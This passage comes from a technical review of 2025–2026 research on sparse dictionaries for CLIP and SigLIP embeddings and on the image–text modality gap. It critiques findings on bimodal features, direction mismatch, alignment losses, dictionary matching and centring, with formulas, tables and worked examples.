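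Deleting features also reduces performance more on data the dictionary was not trained on. On COCO, all six models lose between three and ten points, including the larger OpenCLIP model, which lost nothing on LAION. However, deletion closes the gap on new data better than centring does. With averages taken from LAION, centring reduces the mean distance on COCO from 0.86 to 0.43, while deleting unimodal features reduces it to 0.16. Centring with averages computed on COCO itself would reduce it to zero.

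All of these comparisons start from reconstructed embeddings. For the smaller CLIP model, recall@1 on COCO is 71% with the original embeddings, 53% with the full reconstructions and 43% with the unimodal features deleted. The corresponding accuracies on ImageNet are 60%, 35% and 34%. The finding that deleting unimodal features is harmless on ImageNet therefore applies to embeddings that have already lost much of the detail needed to tell a thousand classes apart. These dictionaries cannot show whether that lost detail is cross-modal in the same way.

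### When removal preserves the ranking

Dhimoïla and colleagues also prove a condition under which removing modality information does not affect retrieval. They write the embedding of a query as v = ω + γ, where ω is modality-specific and γ is shared content, and the two lie in subspaces at right angles to each other. For two candidates $y_i$ and $y_j$ of length one, the difference in their dot products with the query is

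$$v\cdot(y_i-y_j)=\gamma\cdot(y_i-y_j)+\omega\cdot(y_i-y_j)$$

The first term on the right is the content margin, and the second is the modality margin. Removing ω reverses the order of the two candidates exactly when the margins have opposite signs and the modality margin is larger in absolute value. For example, with a content margin of 0.05 and a modality margin of −0.08, j ranks first with ω and i ranks first without it.

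If ω has the same dot product with every candidate, as with a constant bias, the modality margin is always zero and the ranking cannot change. In the more general proposition, ω can vary from image to image, but visual and textual information must be orthogonal. An image's ω is then orthogonal to both the content and the text-specific part of every caption, so every modality margin is again zero.

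Dhimoïla and colleagues consider this condition nearly true in practice. The small losses on LAION are consistent with that for most of the models, but the smaller CLIP model's loss of 12 points is not. The proposition also covers only the removal of ω from the query, whereas the experiment deletes unimodal features from both the query and the candidates and then compares cosines, which depend on the length of what remains. Suppose the query's content is (1, 0) and two captions have the content (0.6, 0) and (0.7, 0.7), with text-specific parts bringing each caption to length one. The second caption scores higher, 0.7 to 0.6. After the text-specific parts are removed and both captions are rescaled to length one, the first scores higher, 1 to 0.71, even though all the orthogonality requirements are met.

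### From a ruby to a sapphire

Bimodal features should also make it easier to edit an image embedding with words. Dhimoïla and colleagues give the example of combining a picture of a ruby with the text "is not red but blue", which should lead to a picture of a sapphire. The usual method adds the two embeddings. In the simple model of the gap, the ruby is at (0.6, 0.8r) and the text at (−0.6, 0.8b), where r and b are perpendicular directions. Their sum is (0, 0.8r + 0.8b), which is halfway between images and texts and unlike either. If the text contributes only its bimodal features, the sum is (0.6, 0.8r + 0.8b). After rescaling to length one, its modality coordinate is 0.47, much closer to the image's 0.6.

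They measured the effect on FashionIQ, a dataset in which each example has a picture of a garment, a short text about what should change, and a picture of the target. They computed the out-of-distribution score by comparing the edited embeddings with those of the target images, and the retrieval score by averaging recall@10 and recall@50.

| Model | Out-of-distribution score, full text | Out-of-distribution score, bimodal features only | Retrieval, full text | Retrieval, bimodal features only |
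|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.97 | 0.77 or 0.63 | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.743 | 0.750 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.788 | 0.790 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.818 | 0.820 |
| SigLIP | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.787 | 0.798 |

The main text gives 0.77 for the first model, but the appendix gives 0.63. The edited embeddings become much more like real image embeddings, although a simple cutoff still detects them more often than chance. Retrieval improves for every model, but by at most two percentage points. For CLIP, the source picture alone already scores 0.567 and the text alone 0.499.

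The out-of-distribution score may improve partly because the edit is smaller. Deleting the text's strongest features usually shortens the added vector, so the result stays closer to the source picture's embedding, which comes from a real image. Adding the full text embedding, scaled down to the same length, would show how much of the effect depends on which features remain.

### Mostly bimodal in 2026, almost all unimodal in 2025

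Papadimitriou and colleagues found that almost all concepts belong to a single modality, while Dhimoïla and colleagues found that the vast majority of features are bimodal. The two results are compatible because the studies trained different dictionaries and counted differently.

Two differences in training, the alignment loss and the use of matching pursuit, favour bimodal features. Matching pursuit had already produced a much flatter distribution of modality scores in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, without an alignment loss. The data also changed, from COCO to pictures and captions from the web.

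The threshold is also loose, because a feature counts as bimodal unless one modality has at least 19 times the energy of the other. A feature that is equally strong whenever it activates can respond to 1,800 images and only 100 texts and still qualify. Dhimoïla and colleagues chose the threshold by checking where pairs of two image-only or two text-only features begin to contribute to the bridge total. They found that other values change little, because most scores lie near 0, 0.5 or 1. Squaring the activations makes scores more extreme, so it cannot explain why more features count as bimodal.

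The largest difference may be that the 2025 result is strongest when features are weighted by energy, while the 2026 statement is about the number of features. In the simple model with 1,000 shared concepts and one feature for each modality, 99.8% of the 1,002 features are bimodal, but the two modality features hold 36% of the squared energy. The real aligned dictionaries also have many moderately strong bimodal features and a few very strong unimodal ones.

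No experiment changes these factors one at a time. The closest uses the smaller BatchTopK dictionary for CLIP, which resembles the 2025 dictionaries but was trained on web data. Most of its matching remains after removing the unimodal features, so a standard dictionary had a substantial set of shared features without being trained to have them.

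## June 2026: The same concept with different directions for images and text

The group-sparse loss and the alignment loss favour dictionaries in which an image and its caption activate the same features. Each feature has a single direction, so sharing features works well only if a concept has nearly the same direction in image and text embeddings. Lee and colleagues questioned this assumption in June 2026 and extended their study in November. They found that image and text features for the same concept are typically about 60 degrees apart, and argue that this mismatch is a key cause of split dictionaries.

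### Measuring the angle

A shared dictionary doesn't suit this measurement because its training already determines which image and text content gets a common direction. Lee and colleagues therefore trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings for each of CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP (Meta's version of CLIP). Each SAE has 8,192 features, with eight active at a time.

To find features with the same meaning, they computed the correlation between the activations of every image feature i and every text feature j over matching pairs:

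$$c_{ij}=\text{Corr}\big(z_i^{\text{img}},\,z_j^{\text{txt}}\big)$$

Unlike the bridge score, this number does not depend on the features' directions, so it is not biased towards pairs that happen to point the same way. For each pair, they then computed the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones.

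Pairs with a higher correlation tended to be closer in direction. But in all four models, even pairs with a correlation of 0.8 or more had distances well above zero. The larger versions of the models showed the same pattern. In CLIP, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42, or an angle of about 55 degrees. For policemen, the correlation was 0.63 and the distance 0.50, or 60 degrees. Two random directions in a space of this size would be close to 90 degrees apart, so the directions of the paired features are related but far from identical.

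Two features can be highly correlated without meaning the same thing. For example, an image feature for baseball fields and a text feature for baseball players would be strongly correlated, but they should have different directions even if the model gives each concept a single direction. To check for this, Lee and colleagues used the object labels of COCO. For each of 65 categories, they chose the image feature that best distinguishes photographs with the object from photographs without it. They chose a text feature in the same way, using captions that mention the object and captions that do not. The average cosine distance between the two features was 0.511, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.489 and an angle of about 61 degrees. The labels make it less likely that the features concern different things, but the best image feature for dogs could still respond mainly to dogs on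 sofas, and the best text feature mainly to dogs at play.

### How much of the angle comes from training

Two SAEs trained on the same embeddings also learn somewhat different directions. To see how much this matters, Lee and colleagues trained two SAEs with different random seeds for each modality and compared all pairs of features with a correlation of at least 0.6. They also ranked the features by how closely they recur across seeds:

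| Features compared | Average cosine distance | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|
| Image with image | 0.168 | 34° |
| Text with text | 0.170 | 34° |
| Image with text | 0.560 | 64° |
| Image with text, both in the most stable 10% | 0.34 | 49° |
| Image with text, both in the most stable 5% | 0.27 | 43° |

Random variation in training explains only a small part of the average distance between images and texts. If each learned direction is the true one plus an independent error, a cosine of 0.83 between two runs on the same modality implies that these errors also multiply the cosine between images and texts by about 0.83. Dividing by 0.83 raises that cosine from 0.44 to 0.53, which reduces the distance from 0.56 to 0.47.

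The control has a weakness. Two image SAEs receive the same inputs, so many of their pairs probably have correlations near 1, while pairs of an image and a text feature probably have correlations closer to the cutoff of 0.6. Distance falls as correlation rises, so a fairer comparison would use pairs with equal correlations.

Among the most stable features, the mismatch is only half the average (last two rows of the table). Papadimitriou and colleagues found that a small set of stable features holds nearly all of a dictionary's energy. If the same is true of these SAEs, the concepts that matter most for reconstruction differ much less between images and texts than a typical feature does. However, the most stable 5% of features supply only 4.2% of the pairs.

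Lee and colleagues offer a possible reason for such differences between concepts. Contrastive training raises the similarity of matching pairs. In their model, a concept with image direction $\phi_i$ and text direction $\psi_i$ contributes to the average similarity in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^2\mid z_i\neq 0\big]\;\phi_i\cdot\psi_i$$

so aligning the two directions of a strong concept raises the similarity more than aligning those of a weak one. They expect frequent concepts to be better aligned for the same reason, although the formula gives every concept the same frequency and so covers only strength.

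### Why reconstruction separates the two directions

For their proofs, Lee and colleagues assume that an image and its caption have the same code z and differ only in the directions:

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\phi_i,\qquad y=\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\psi_i$$

Each of the n concepts is inactive with probability s. The analysis considers the limit as s approaches 1, where nearly every embedding with any active concept has only one. The SAE keeps only its highest score, and it uses the same directions for encoding and decoding.

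If the dictionary has room for at least 2n features, the reconstruction error is lowest when every image direction and every text direction has its own feature. An image that contains only a dog is a multiple of the image direction for dogs, so a single active feature can reconstruct it exactly only if it points in that direction. The same is true of captions and the text direction. Images of dogs and captions about dogs therefore activate different features if there is any angle between the two directions, however small. This explanation doesn't need the cutoff effect that Papadimitriou and colleagues proposed.

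The result depends heavily on allowing only one active feature. With cosine 0.489, the image and text directions of a concept lie on either side of a midpoint direction w:

$$\phi=0.863\,w+0.505\,r,\qquad \psi=0.863\,w-0.505\,r$$

where r is at a right angle to w. A dictionary that may use more features can represent the concept by w in both modalities and add r or −r to correct the difference. If all concepts have the same r, one extra active feature per embedding is enough, as in the earlier model with a single modality coordinate. If every concept has a different r, an embedding with eight concepts may need eight extra features. Kaushik and colleagues needed only one extra feature for their theorem because it requires an image and its caption to share a single feature, not all of them.

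Lee and colleagues write that SAEs with several active features and bias terms can behave approximately like the one in the proof. But their artificial data are far from the limit they study. Each image contains about 15 concepts on average, since each of the 1,536 possible concepts is active with a probability of 1%.

### What happens when there are too few features

A dictionary with fewer than 2n features has to represent some directions together. Lee and colleagues prove that, in the same limit, the best solution sorts the directions into groups and gives each group the feature that preserves as much of its energy as possible. For two equally strong directions with cosine ρ, this feature points midway between them, and the reconstruction loses (1 − ρ)/2 of each direction's mean squared activation.

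The grouping depends on angles and strengths, not on meaning. Suppose the image directions for dogs and wolves have a cosine of 0.7, while the image and text directions for dogs have a cosine of 0.489. Merging dogs with wolves loses 15% of the squared activation, and merging the two dog directions loses 26%. The dictionary would therefore learn a feature for dogs and wolves in photographs before it learned one for dogs in both modalities, so making a dictionary smaller does not reliably produce shared features. A large dictionary can also have too few usable features if many of them are dead.

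### When an alignment loss merges two directions

The alignment loss of Dhimoïla and colleagues rewards common activations, so at some strength it should outweigh the loss of accuracy. Lee and colleagues calculate this strength for a single concept, using the product of the activations as the reward. For a concept with a mean squared activation of 1, the two candidate solutions have these losses:

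| Solution | Reconstruction error, image plus text | Product of activations | Total loss with weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate features | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One feature at the midpoint | 1 − ρ | (1 + ρ)/2 | (1 − ρ) − λ(1 + ρ)/2 |

The midpoint has the lower total when

$$\lambda>\frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}$$

For ρ = 0.489, this weight is 1.022/1.489, or about 0.69. Above it, the two directions share a feature that lies about 30 degrees from each, and the error for each modality is 0.511/2, or about 26%, of the mean squared activation.

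The group-sparse loss has two thresholds. Merging starts at the lower one, and above the upper one the loss is smallest when the concept activates no feature at all:

$$\kappa=\frac{\mathbb{E}[z^2]}{\mathbb{E}[z]},\qquad \lambda_{\text{merge}}=\frac{\kappa\,(1-\rho)}{2-\sqrt{1+\rho}},\qquad \lambda_{\text{off}}=\kappa\,\sqrt{1+\rho}$$

The factor κ appears because this penalty grows with the activation and the error grows with its square. It is 1 if the concept always activates at 1. With that value, the thresholds for several cosines are:

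| Cosine of the two directions | Alignment loss merges above | Group-sparse loss merges above | Group-sparse loss switches off above | Error per modality after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.489 (65 COCO categories) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| 0.73 (most stable 5%) | 0.31 | 0.39 | 1.32 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.40 | 0.03 |

Researchers use much lower weights in practice, but these must be converted before they can be compared. If an embedding has 32 equally strong features at right angles to one another, each activation is about 0.18. The group-sparse loss then merges two directions with a cosine of 0.489 only if its weight is above about 0.12. Kaushik and colleagues chose a weight of 0.05, which by this calculation merges only directions with a cosine above about 0.8.

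Dhimoïla and colleagues used a weight near 0.0001. They also normalised the codes, which makes their reward a cosine instead of a product and changes the threshold weight for a single concept from 0.69 to 0.51. If training also averages the squared error over 512 coordinates, the threshold drops to 0.001, which is still ten times the weight they used. At their weight, the loss would merge only directions with a cosine above 0.95. This fits their test on artificial data, where the loss made a large difference only for almost identical directions.

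### Matching two dictionaries after training

Lee and colleagues propose to keep the two dictionaries separate and match their features afterwards. They choose the matching P with the Hungarian algorithm, as in the earlier stability test, but apply it to the correlations $c_{ij}$ instead of the directions:

$$\max_P\;\sum_i c_{i,P(i)}$$

They then give each text feature the number of its image partner. If image feature 1,789 and text feature 1,654 both stand for baseball, the two features get the same number but keep their own directions. This makes the sparse codes of images and texts comparable without changing the reconstructions.

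The first test of this used artificial embeddings with 1,024 shared, 512 image-only and 512 text-only concepts. When the image and text directions of a concept were close but not identical, a shared SAE tended to merge them, which increased its errors. Two separate SAEs with the same total number of parameters avoided this. When the directions were identical, the shared SAE was more accurate because it could use one feature where the separate SAEs needed two.

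At a cosine distance of 0.5, strengthening the alignment loss made the codes more similar but the recovered directions worse, and strengthening the group-sparse loss eventually made both worse. Separate SAEs with matching did better on both measures. However, these data suit that method because the image and text in each pair have exactly the same active shared concepts, which makes the correlations unusually informative.

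### The comparison on real embeddings

For the main comparison, Lee and colleagues trained all methods on CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings of 2.82 million pairs from CC3M, with 32 active features and equal numbers of parameters. They then used only the sparse codes to match COCO images with captions and to classify ImageNet pictures:

| Method | Squared error on COCO | Image-to-text recall@1 | Text-to-image recall@1 | ImageNet accuracy |
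|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared SAE with alignment loss | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared SAE with group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

Matching gives more than twice the recall of any other method, but the group-sparse loss is still slightly better on ImageNet. The unmatched SAEs perform at chance because their features are numbered arbitrarily. The low result for the alignment loss is weak evidence about the original method, which used matching pursuit. Image-to-text recall for the alignment loss also varied by 1.9 points between runs.

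Separate dictionaries reconstruct the embeddings hardly any better than a shared one (0.089 against 0.090), as one would expect if the shared dictionary is already largely split into image-only and text-only features. The comparison lacks a baseline that uses the Hungarian algorithm to match these two groups of features within a shared SAE. If that raised recall to about 16%, the benefit would come from the matching, and separate training would be unnecessary.

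The matches also agree better with the object labels. For 29 of the 65 COCO categories, the algorithm paired the image feature and the text feature that best indicate the object. The count was 16 for the shared SAE, 18 with the alignment loss and five with the group-sparse loss. Matching still misses the best pair for more than half of the categories, perhaps because one image feature often corresponds to several text features, as the bridges for bananas showed.

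One-to-one pairs are too restrictive. In a single run, the Hungarian algorithm, which matches features one-to-one, reached an image-to-text recall@1 of 18.7%, while Procrustes alignment reached 25.5%. Procrustes alignment rotates one whole set of codes to fit the other, so it can connect one feature with a mixture of many, but individual features then no longer have clear partners.

Lee and colleagues also used the pairs to steer image searches. For a category such as elephants, they chose the text feature that captions about elephants activate most distinctly and looked up its image partner. They added the partner's direction to the embeddings of 100 photographs without elephants and searched for the closest images. Photographs containing the target object ranked higher with this method than with the alternatives they tested. This is good evidence that the paired features represent the same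 concept, because the text feature was chosen using only captions and its partner's direction had to work on images.

With other settings and models, the advantage is less consistent:

| Embeddings and active features | Recall@1: shared | Recall@1: group-sparse | Recall@1: matched | ImageNet: shared | ImageNet: group-sparse | ImageNet: matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 16 | 3.0% | 5.1% | 13.3% | 12.6% | 20.3% | 22.9% |
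| CLIP ViT-B/32, 64 | 9.8% | 11.8% | 11.2% | 15.0% | 33.0% | 19.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 32 | 18.2% | 14.2% | 22.6% | 38.9% | 45.0% | 35.9% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, 32 | 8.9% | 10.1% | 21.0% | 18.7% | 34.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, 32 | 26.5% | 23.7% | 27.4% | 50.9% | 53.9% | 42.4% |

In the larger OpenCLIP model, the matched SAEs lead the ordinary shared SAE by 0.9 points in image-to-text recall, less than the 2.2-point variation between runs. They are 8.5 points worse on ImageNet. Yet the distances between image and text features are similar in large and small models. A shared dictionary can therefore contain many useful common features despite the mismatch.

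Recall also depends on the number of active features. As this number increases from 16 to 64, the shared SAE's recall rises from 3.0% to 9.8%, while the matched SAEs' recall peaks at 32. With more active features, the shared SAE can represent both a common direction and a correction, which it cannot do with the single active feature assumed in the proof. Every code can also carry more information, but that alone would not explain why the matched SAEs' recall falls above 32.

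### The assumption that an image and its caption share one code

Captions leave out much of what a photograph shows, so the codes of a photograph and its caption are rarely equal. Suppose dogs and grass each have one direction, the same for images and texts, and these two directions are at right angles. A photograph of a dog on grass has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and its caption, "a dog", has the embedding (1, 0). The cosine between them is 0.8, even though neither concept has separate directions for images and texts.

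Omissions can also distort the measured angles. If most photographs of dogs show grass and most captions don't mention it, an image SAE with eight active features may learn a single feature near (0.8, 0.6) for both, while the text SAE would learn (1, 0). The two features would be strongly correlated, and each would be the best indicator of dogs in its SAE, but they would be 37 degrees apart. Part of the mismatch may therefore come from what captions leave out rather than from different directions for the same concept. Training the SAEs on captions that describe everything in the picture would help to distinguish these explanations.

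The same assumption weakens a proposition about the modality gap. Lee and colleagues prove that a gap implies a direction mismatch for at least one concept, because if all directions were equal, equal codes would give equal embeddings and every matching pair would have a cosine of 1. But they define a gap as an average cosine below 1, a much weaker condition than images and texts occupying separate regions. For example, four concepts could lie on a circle at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, with each image 20 degrees further round and each caption 20 degrees back. Matching pairs would have a cosine of 0.77, which counts as a gap under their definition. Yet the image and text averages would coincide and no straight line would separate the two groups, so the directions would differ without a modality gap in the usual sense.

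If an image and its caption shared one code, the natural design would be a single encoder with two decoders, as in VL-SAE. *SAVERA* (2026) uses this design to connect a vision model with a language model. It encodes visual, adapted visual and text representations with one encoder, decodes each with a separate decoder, and adds losses that align the adapted visual codes with those of captions. Lee and colleagues did not include such a design in their comparison.

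### Whether a common offset could produce the angles

A much simpler difference could look like a separate mismatch for every concept. Suppose that each image direction contains the same modality component γ and each text direction contains −γ:

$$\phi_i=\big(\gamma,\ \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,u_i\big),\qquad \psi_i=\big(-\gamma,\ \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,u_i\big)$$

Here $u_i$ is the same for both modalities. The cosine of the two directions is 1 − 2γ², so γ = 0.505 gives the measured 0.489. The concepts themselves would then be perfectly aligned, and only the modality coordinate would differ, as in the earlier model of the gap.

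This probably isn't the full explanation, because it predicts a larger gap than CLIP has. If every embedding contained one concept, γ = 0.505 would put the image and text averages 1.01 apart, but Liang and colleagues measured 0.82. With several concepts per embedding, the averages would be even further apart, because the offsets all point the same way and add up, while the concept parts point in different directions. With eight equally strong features whose concept parts are at right angles, the averages would be 1.71 apart.

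We can also calculate the angle from the actual gap. A gap of 0.82 gives a cosine distance of 0.34 if a single feature carries it, but only 0.05 if eight equally strong features share it. Real activations are unequal, so the offset probably contributes between 0.05 and 0.34. The measured distance is 0.51, so something else has to account for the rest.

The features may not need to represent the offset. Lee and colleagues used bias terms in their experiments. If the decoder adds one of these back, each SAE can store the average of its own modality in it. Lee and colleagues followed the training procedure of Papadimitriou and colleagues, whose SAEs have no such decoder bias. Without one, a few constantly active features could still represent the average, much like the strong unimodal features that Dhimoïla and colleagues describe as modality biases.

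The classifier test of Papadimitriou and colleagues is further evidence against a large common offset. A direction with γ = 0.505 would be about 60 degrees from the mean difference Δ. By the earlier formula, with a spread of 0.05, it would separate images from texts almost perfectly. Many unimodal features in CLIP separate them barely better than chance, so they cannot contain an offset this large. However, these features come from shared dictionaries, and features from separate dictionaries could differ.

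An easy, direct test would be to remove the component along Δ from each matched pair of directions, rescale them to length one and measure the angle again. If a common offset is the cause, the distance should fall to about the 0.17 found within one modality. Training both SAEs on centred embeddings would be a stricter test, because it removes the offset before the SAEs learn any directions.

Separate work also suggests that text directions do not fit images unchanged. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) describe images as weighted sums of word embeddings, as SpLiCE does, but argue that word embeddings cannot fully reconstruct an image embedding because images and texts have different geometries. Their method, GRACE, therefore learns an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects all the word embeddings together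 and keeps the angles between them. It is trained to preserve the similarities between images and to keep each reconstruction closest to its own original, rather than to reconstruct embeddings exactly.

The need for such a matrix is consistent with a direction mismatch, but it doesn't show that the mismatch differs between concepts. In the offset model, a reflection that reverses the sign of the modality coordinate turns every text direction into the matching image direction. Peirone and colleagues could therefore learn a useful Q even if a common offset were the only difference. If the mismatch varied between concepts, no single rotation or reflection could remove all of the error.

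## 2026: What happens when the gap is removed

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 close the modality gap, by shifting the embeddings or by changing how a model learns them, and measure what gets better or worse. They do not use sparse dictionaries, but they help show which parts of the difference between images and texts matter for matching, and so what unimodal features could represent.

### What a shift does to a ranking

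The simplest way to change the gap is to add the same vector c to every text embedding. For an image query x, the difference between the scores of two captions stays the same:

$$x\cdot(y_i+c)-x\cdot(y_j+c)=x\cdot(y_i-y_j)$$

The order of the captions therefore does not change, however large c is. With a caption as the query, the order of the images can change, because image i gains its own amount:

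$$x_i\cdot(y+c)=x_i\cdot y+c\cdot x_i$$

Suppose a caption has similarities of 0.30 and 0.28 with two images, and the images have dot products of 0.10 and 0.14 with c. The shift adds these dot products to the similarities, giving scores of 0.40 and 0.42, so the second image now ranks first. Dhimoïla and colleagues prove a general limit on such reversals. For example, if the added amounts differ by at most 0.04 across the images, only images whose original scores were within 0.04 of each other can change places.

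With dot products, then, shifting the query can change the ranking, but shifting the candidates does not. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of $y_i+c$, which can differ between captions, so shifting the candidates can change the ranking too. If $c$ is at a right angle to all the variation within each modality, neither shift changes the ranking, because $c\cdot x_i$ and the length of $y_i+c$ are then the same for every item.

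Centring shifts both modalities. Before rescaling, it gives caption i the score

$$(x-\bar{x})\cdot(y_i-\bar{y})=x\cdot y_i-\bar{x}\cdot y_i+\text{terms that are the same for every caption}$$

Each caption loses its similarity to the average image, so captions that resemble all images a little move down the list.

### Images and texts in one pool

A constant modality component doesn't affect the ranking in a search through captions alone, because it shifts every score equally. In a mixed pool, it raises the scores of candidates in the query's own modality relative to the others. In the earlier model with modality coordinates of 0.6 and −0.6, this advantage is 0.72, while a perfect match in content adds only 0.64. For a text query, even the best image therefore ranks below every unrelated text.

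Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect in *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* by replacing text documents with screenshots of the same text. Because the content doesn't change, a model without a gap should do equally well at any mixture of the two. They measured NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results appear near the top of the first ten. CLIP scored 0.22 with texts only, 0.02 with 99% screenshots and 0.36 with screenshots only. At 99%, a corpus of 3,000 documents would still contain 30 texts, enough to fill the first ten places whatever they are about. A simulation that gave every screenshot a similarity of zero produced nearly the same curve.

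Li and colleagues then centred the embeddings by subtracting separate averages for queries, text documents and images. They separated queries from text documents because queries are shorter. Centring largely flattened the curve. They also built a benchmark from four datasets in which documents contain an image, text or both. On this benchmark, centring raised NDCG@10 by an average of 15 points (on a scale of 100) for the larger CLIP model and 26 points for SigLIP, which has a wider gap.

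In September 2026, Sharma and Saxena tested a harder case, in which the only relevant result has the opposite modality to the query. They pooled images and captions from COCO or Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs, in three proportions. They compared centring with deleting a single direction, the main direction of variation in the pooled embeddings, which nearly coincides with Δ:

| Treatment | NDCG@10 | Dominance of the query's own modality (1 = complete) | Agreement with the original order within a modality |
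|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0002 | 0.9999 | 1.000 |
| Deleting the second-strongest direction | 0.0013 | 0.9993 | 0.872 |
| Deleting the main direction | 0.2160 | 0.7952 | 0.896 |
| Centring | 0.2417 | 0.8175 | 0.796 |

One direction thus accounts for most of the benefit of centring. But the query's own modality still dominates the results after either treatment. The test itself may cause part of this. Each photograph has several captions, and if a caption query finds another caption of the same photograph, the test counts the result as wrong even though its meaning fits.

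### Four ways to remove one direction

Sharma and Saxena also compared operations that researchers often describe alike as removing the gap. Write β for an embedding's coordinate along the main direction. The first operation subtracts the modality's average β and keeps the differences between individual embeddings. The second deletes β entirely. The third deletes it and rescales the result to length one, and the fourth is full centring followed by rescaling. The table shows the average changes over several CLIP and SigLIP models, where mean recall is the average of recall@1, recall@5 and recall@10:

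| Operation | Zero-shot accuracy (percentage points) | Mean recall, ordinary retrieval | NDCG@10, mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average coordinate | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete the coordinate | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete the coordinate and rescale | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Centre and rescale | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

The first two operations leave almost exactly the same gap, about 0.058, but still reduce accuracy and recall. The shift algebra explains why even the mildest operation changes the answers. Shifting the captions has no effect on an image query, so the whole change comes from shifting the image. This removes the product of the average image coordinate and the caption's coordinate, a term that favours the same captions for every image. In classification, removing it changed 27% of the predictions. About 7.8% of all images went from right to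 wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right. The other changes replaced one wrong class with another.

The third operation does more harm because the lengths after deletion differ. If two captions have coordinates of 0.5 and 0.7, the lengths that remain are 0.87 and 0.71. Suppose their remaining dot products with an image are 0.50 and 0.45. Dividing by the lengths turns these into 0.58 and 0.63, which reverses the order. Sharma and Saxena correct this by multiplying each candidate's cosine by a power of its remaining length. For image queries, they estimate the exponent as

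$$\gamma=1+\frac{|\bar\beta_{\text{img}}|}{|\bar\beta_{\text{txt}}|\;\bar{S}}$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the average cosine of matching pairs after deletion and rescaling. An exponent of 1 undoes the rescaling, and the second term approximately restores the preference for certain captions that the deletion removed. The correction raised mean recall from 0.707 to 0.844, close to the original 0.851. A single exponent for all models and datasets reached 0.841, so the formula mattered less for the average than for predicting which cases need a stronger correction.

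If a dictionary had one image feature and one text feature along this direction, their activations would indicate the modality but also vary between captions. This variation affects retrieval, so deleting the features would reduce recall somewhat, even if they contained nothing that an image shares specifically with its own caption.

### A shift that changes no answers

In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) study the ideal case, where Δ is at a right angle to all variation within each modality. They prove that when candidates are ranked by distance, moving them along Δ preserves every nearest neighbour. Closing the gap would therefore not change accuracy, but they also prove that it would make the answers more resistant to noise.

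The choice between two captions for an image depends on which side of the boundary between them the image lies. Noise in the captions tilts this boundary, which affects a distant image more than a close one. If the noise has a spread of σ in each coordinate and the image is at distance r from the captions' midpoint, the noise changes the nearer caption's lead by a random amount with a spread of √2·σ·r. With a lead of 0.03 and σ = 0.025, the noise reverses the choice in about 24% of cases at a distance of 1.2 and in about 8% at 0.6.

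The gain depends on the ranking rule. With plain dot products, moving all the captions by the same vector cannot change their order for an image query, with or without noise, so the program would have to move the image instead.

Chowers and colleagues ran experiments on zero-shot classification and multiple-choice questions about pictures. Closing the gap made the models' answers more stable under random noise and left accuracy almost unchanged. The answers were also more stable when they rounded the coordinates to a limited number of values to save memory. That test is rather harsh because they divided the range from −3 to 3 into equal steps. With 256 steps, each would be 0.023 wide, about half the size of a typical coordinate in a 512-dimensional embedding. Closing the gap also improved accuracy when the answer texts were rephrased, although rephrasing violates the theorem's assumptions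 by moving all the texts in similar ways.

In real models, Δ is only approximately at right angles to the deviations of individual embeddings from their mean. Chowers and colleagues report cosines near zero between them, but two random directions in 512 dimensions also typically have a cosine of only about 0.04 in size. The losses Sharma and Saxena measured show that even small variation along the gap can matter. Chowers and colleagues therefore first subtract from Δ its components along the main directions of variation among the candidates. For some models this leaves only a small part of Δ, and removing more of the gap then lowers accuracy.

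Unimodal features that stored only the perpendicular offset would not affect ordinary matching, so they cannot explain why the smaller CLIP model had lower recall without its unimodal features.

### Retrieval against grouping

The studies described so far alter finished embeddings. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues, January 2026) instead changes the training by adding two terms to the contrastive loss. One reduces the squared distance between matching embeddings, and the other spreads the midpoints of the pairs over the sphere so that the embeddings do not all collapse to one point.

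They argue that retrieval needs only the right order of similarities, whereas grouping images and texts by subject depends on absolute distances. Their printed derivation moves images and texts by the same vector, which would shift each group's centre along with its members and leave the distances unchanged. The argument works if the two modalities each move half the gap in opposite directions, because each member's squared distance from the centre then grows by a quarter of the squared gap.

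On COCO they compared models with a learned temperature, a fixed temperature and the two new terms. To test grouping, they let an algorithm sort images and captions into clusters. They scored the clusters by V-Measure, which is 100 if the clusters match the object classes perfectly. They also measured how often an item's nearest neighbours predict its class. Their average cosines make it possible to separate the common offset from the remaining difference within pairs:

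$$\mathbb{E}\|x-y\|^2=\|\Delta\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|(x-y)-\Delta\|^2$$

| Training | Gap | Squared distance due to the gap | Remaining squared distance | Recall@1 | V-Measure | Nearest-neighbour accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
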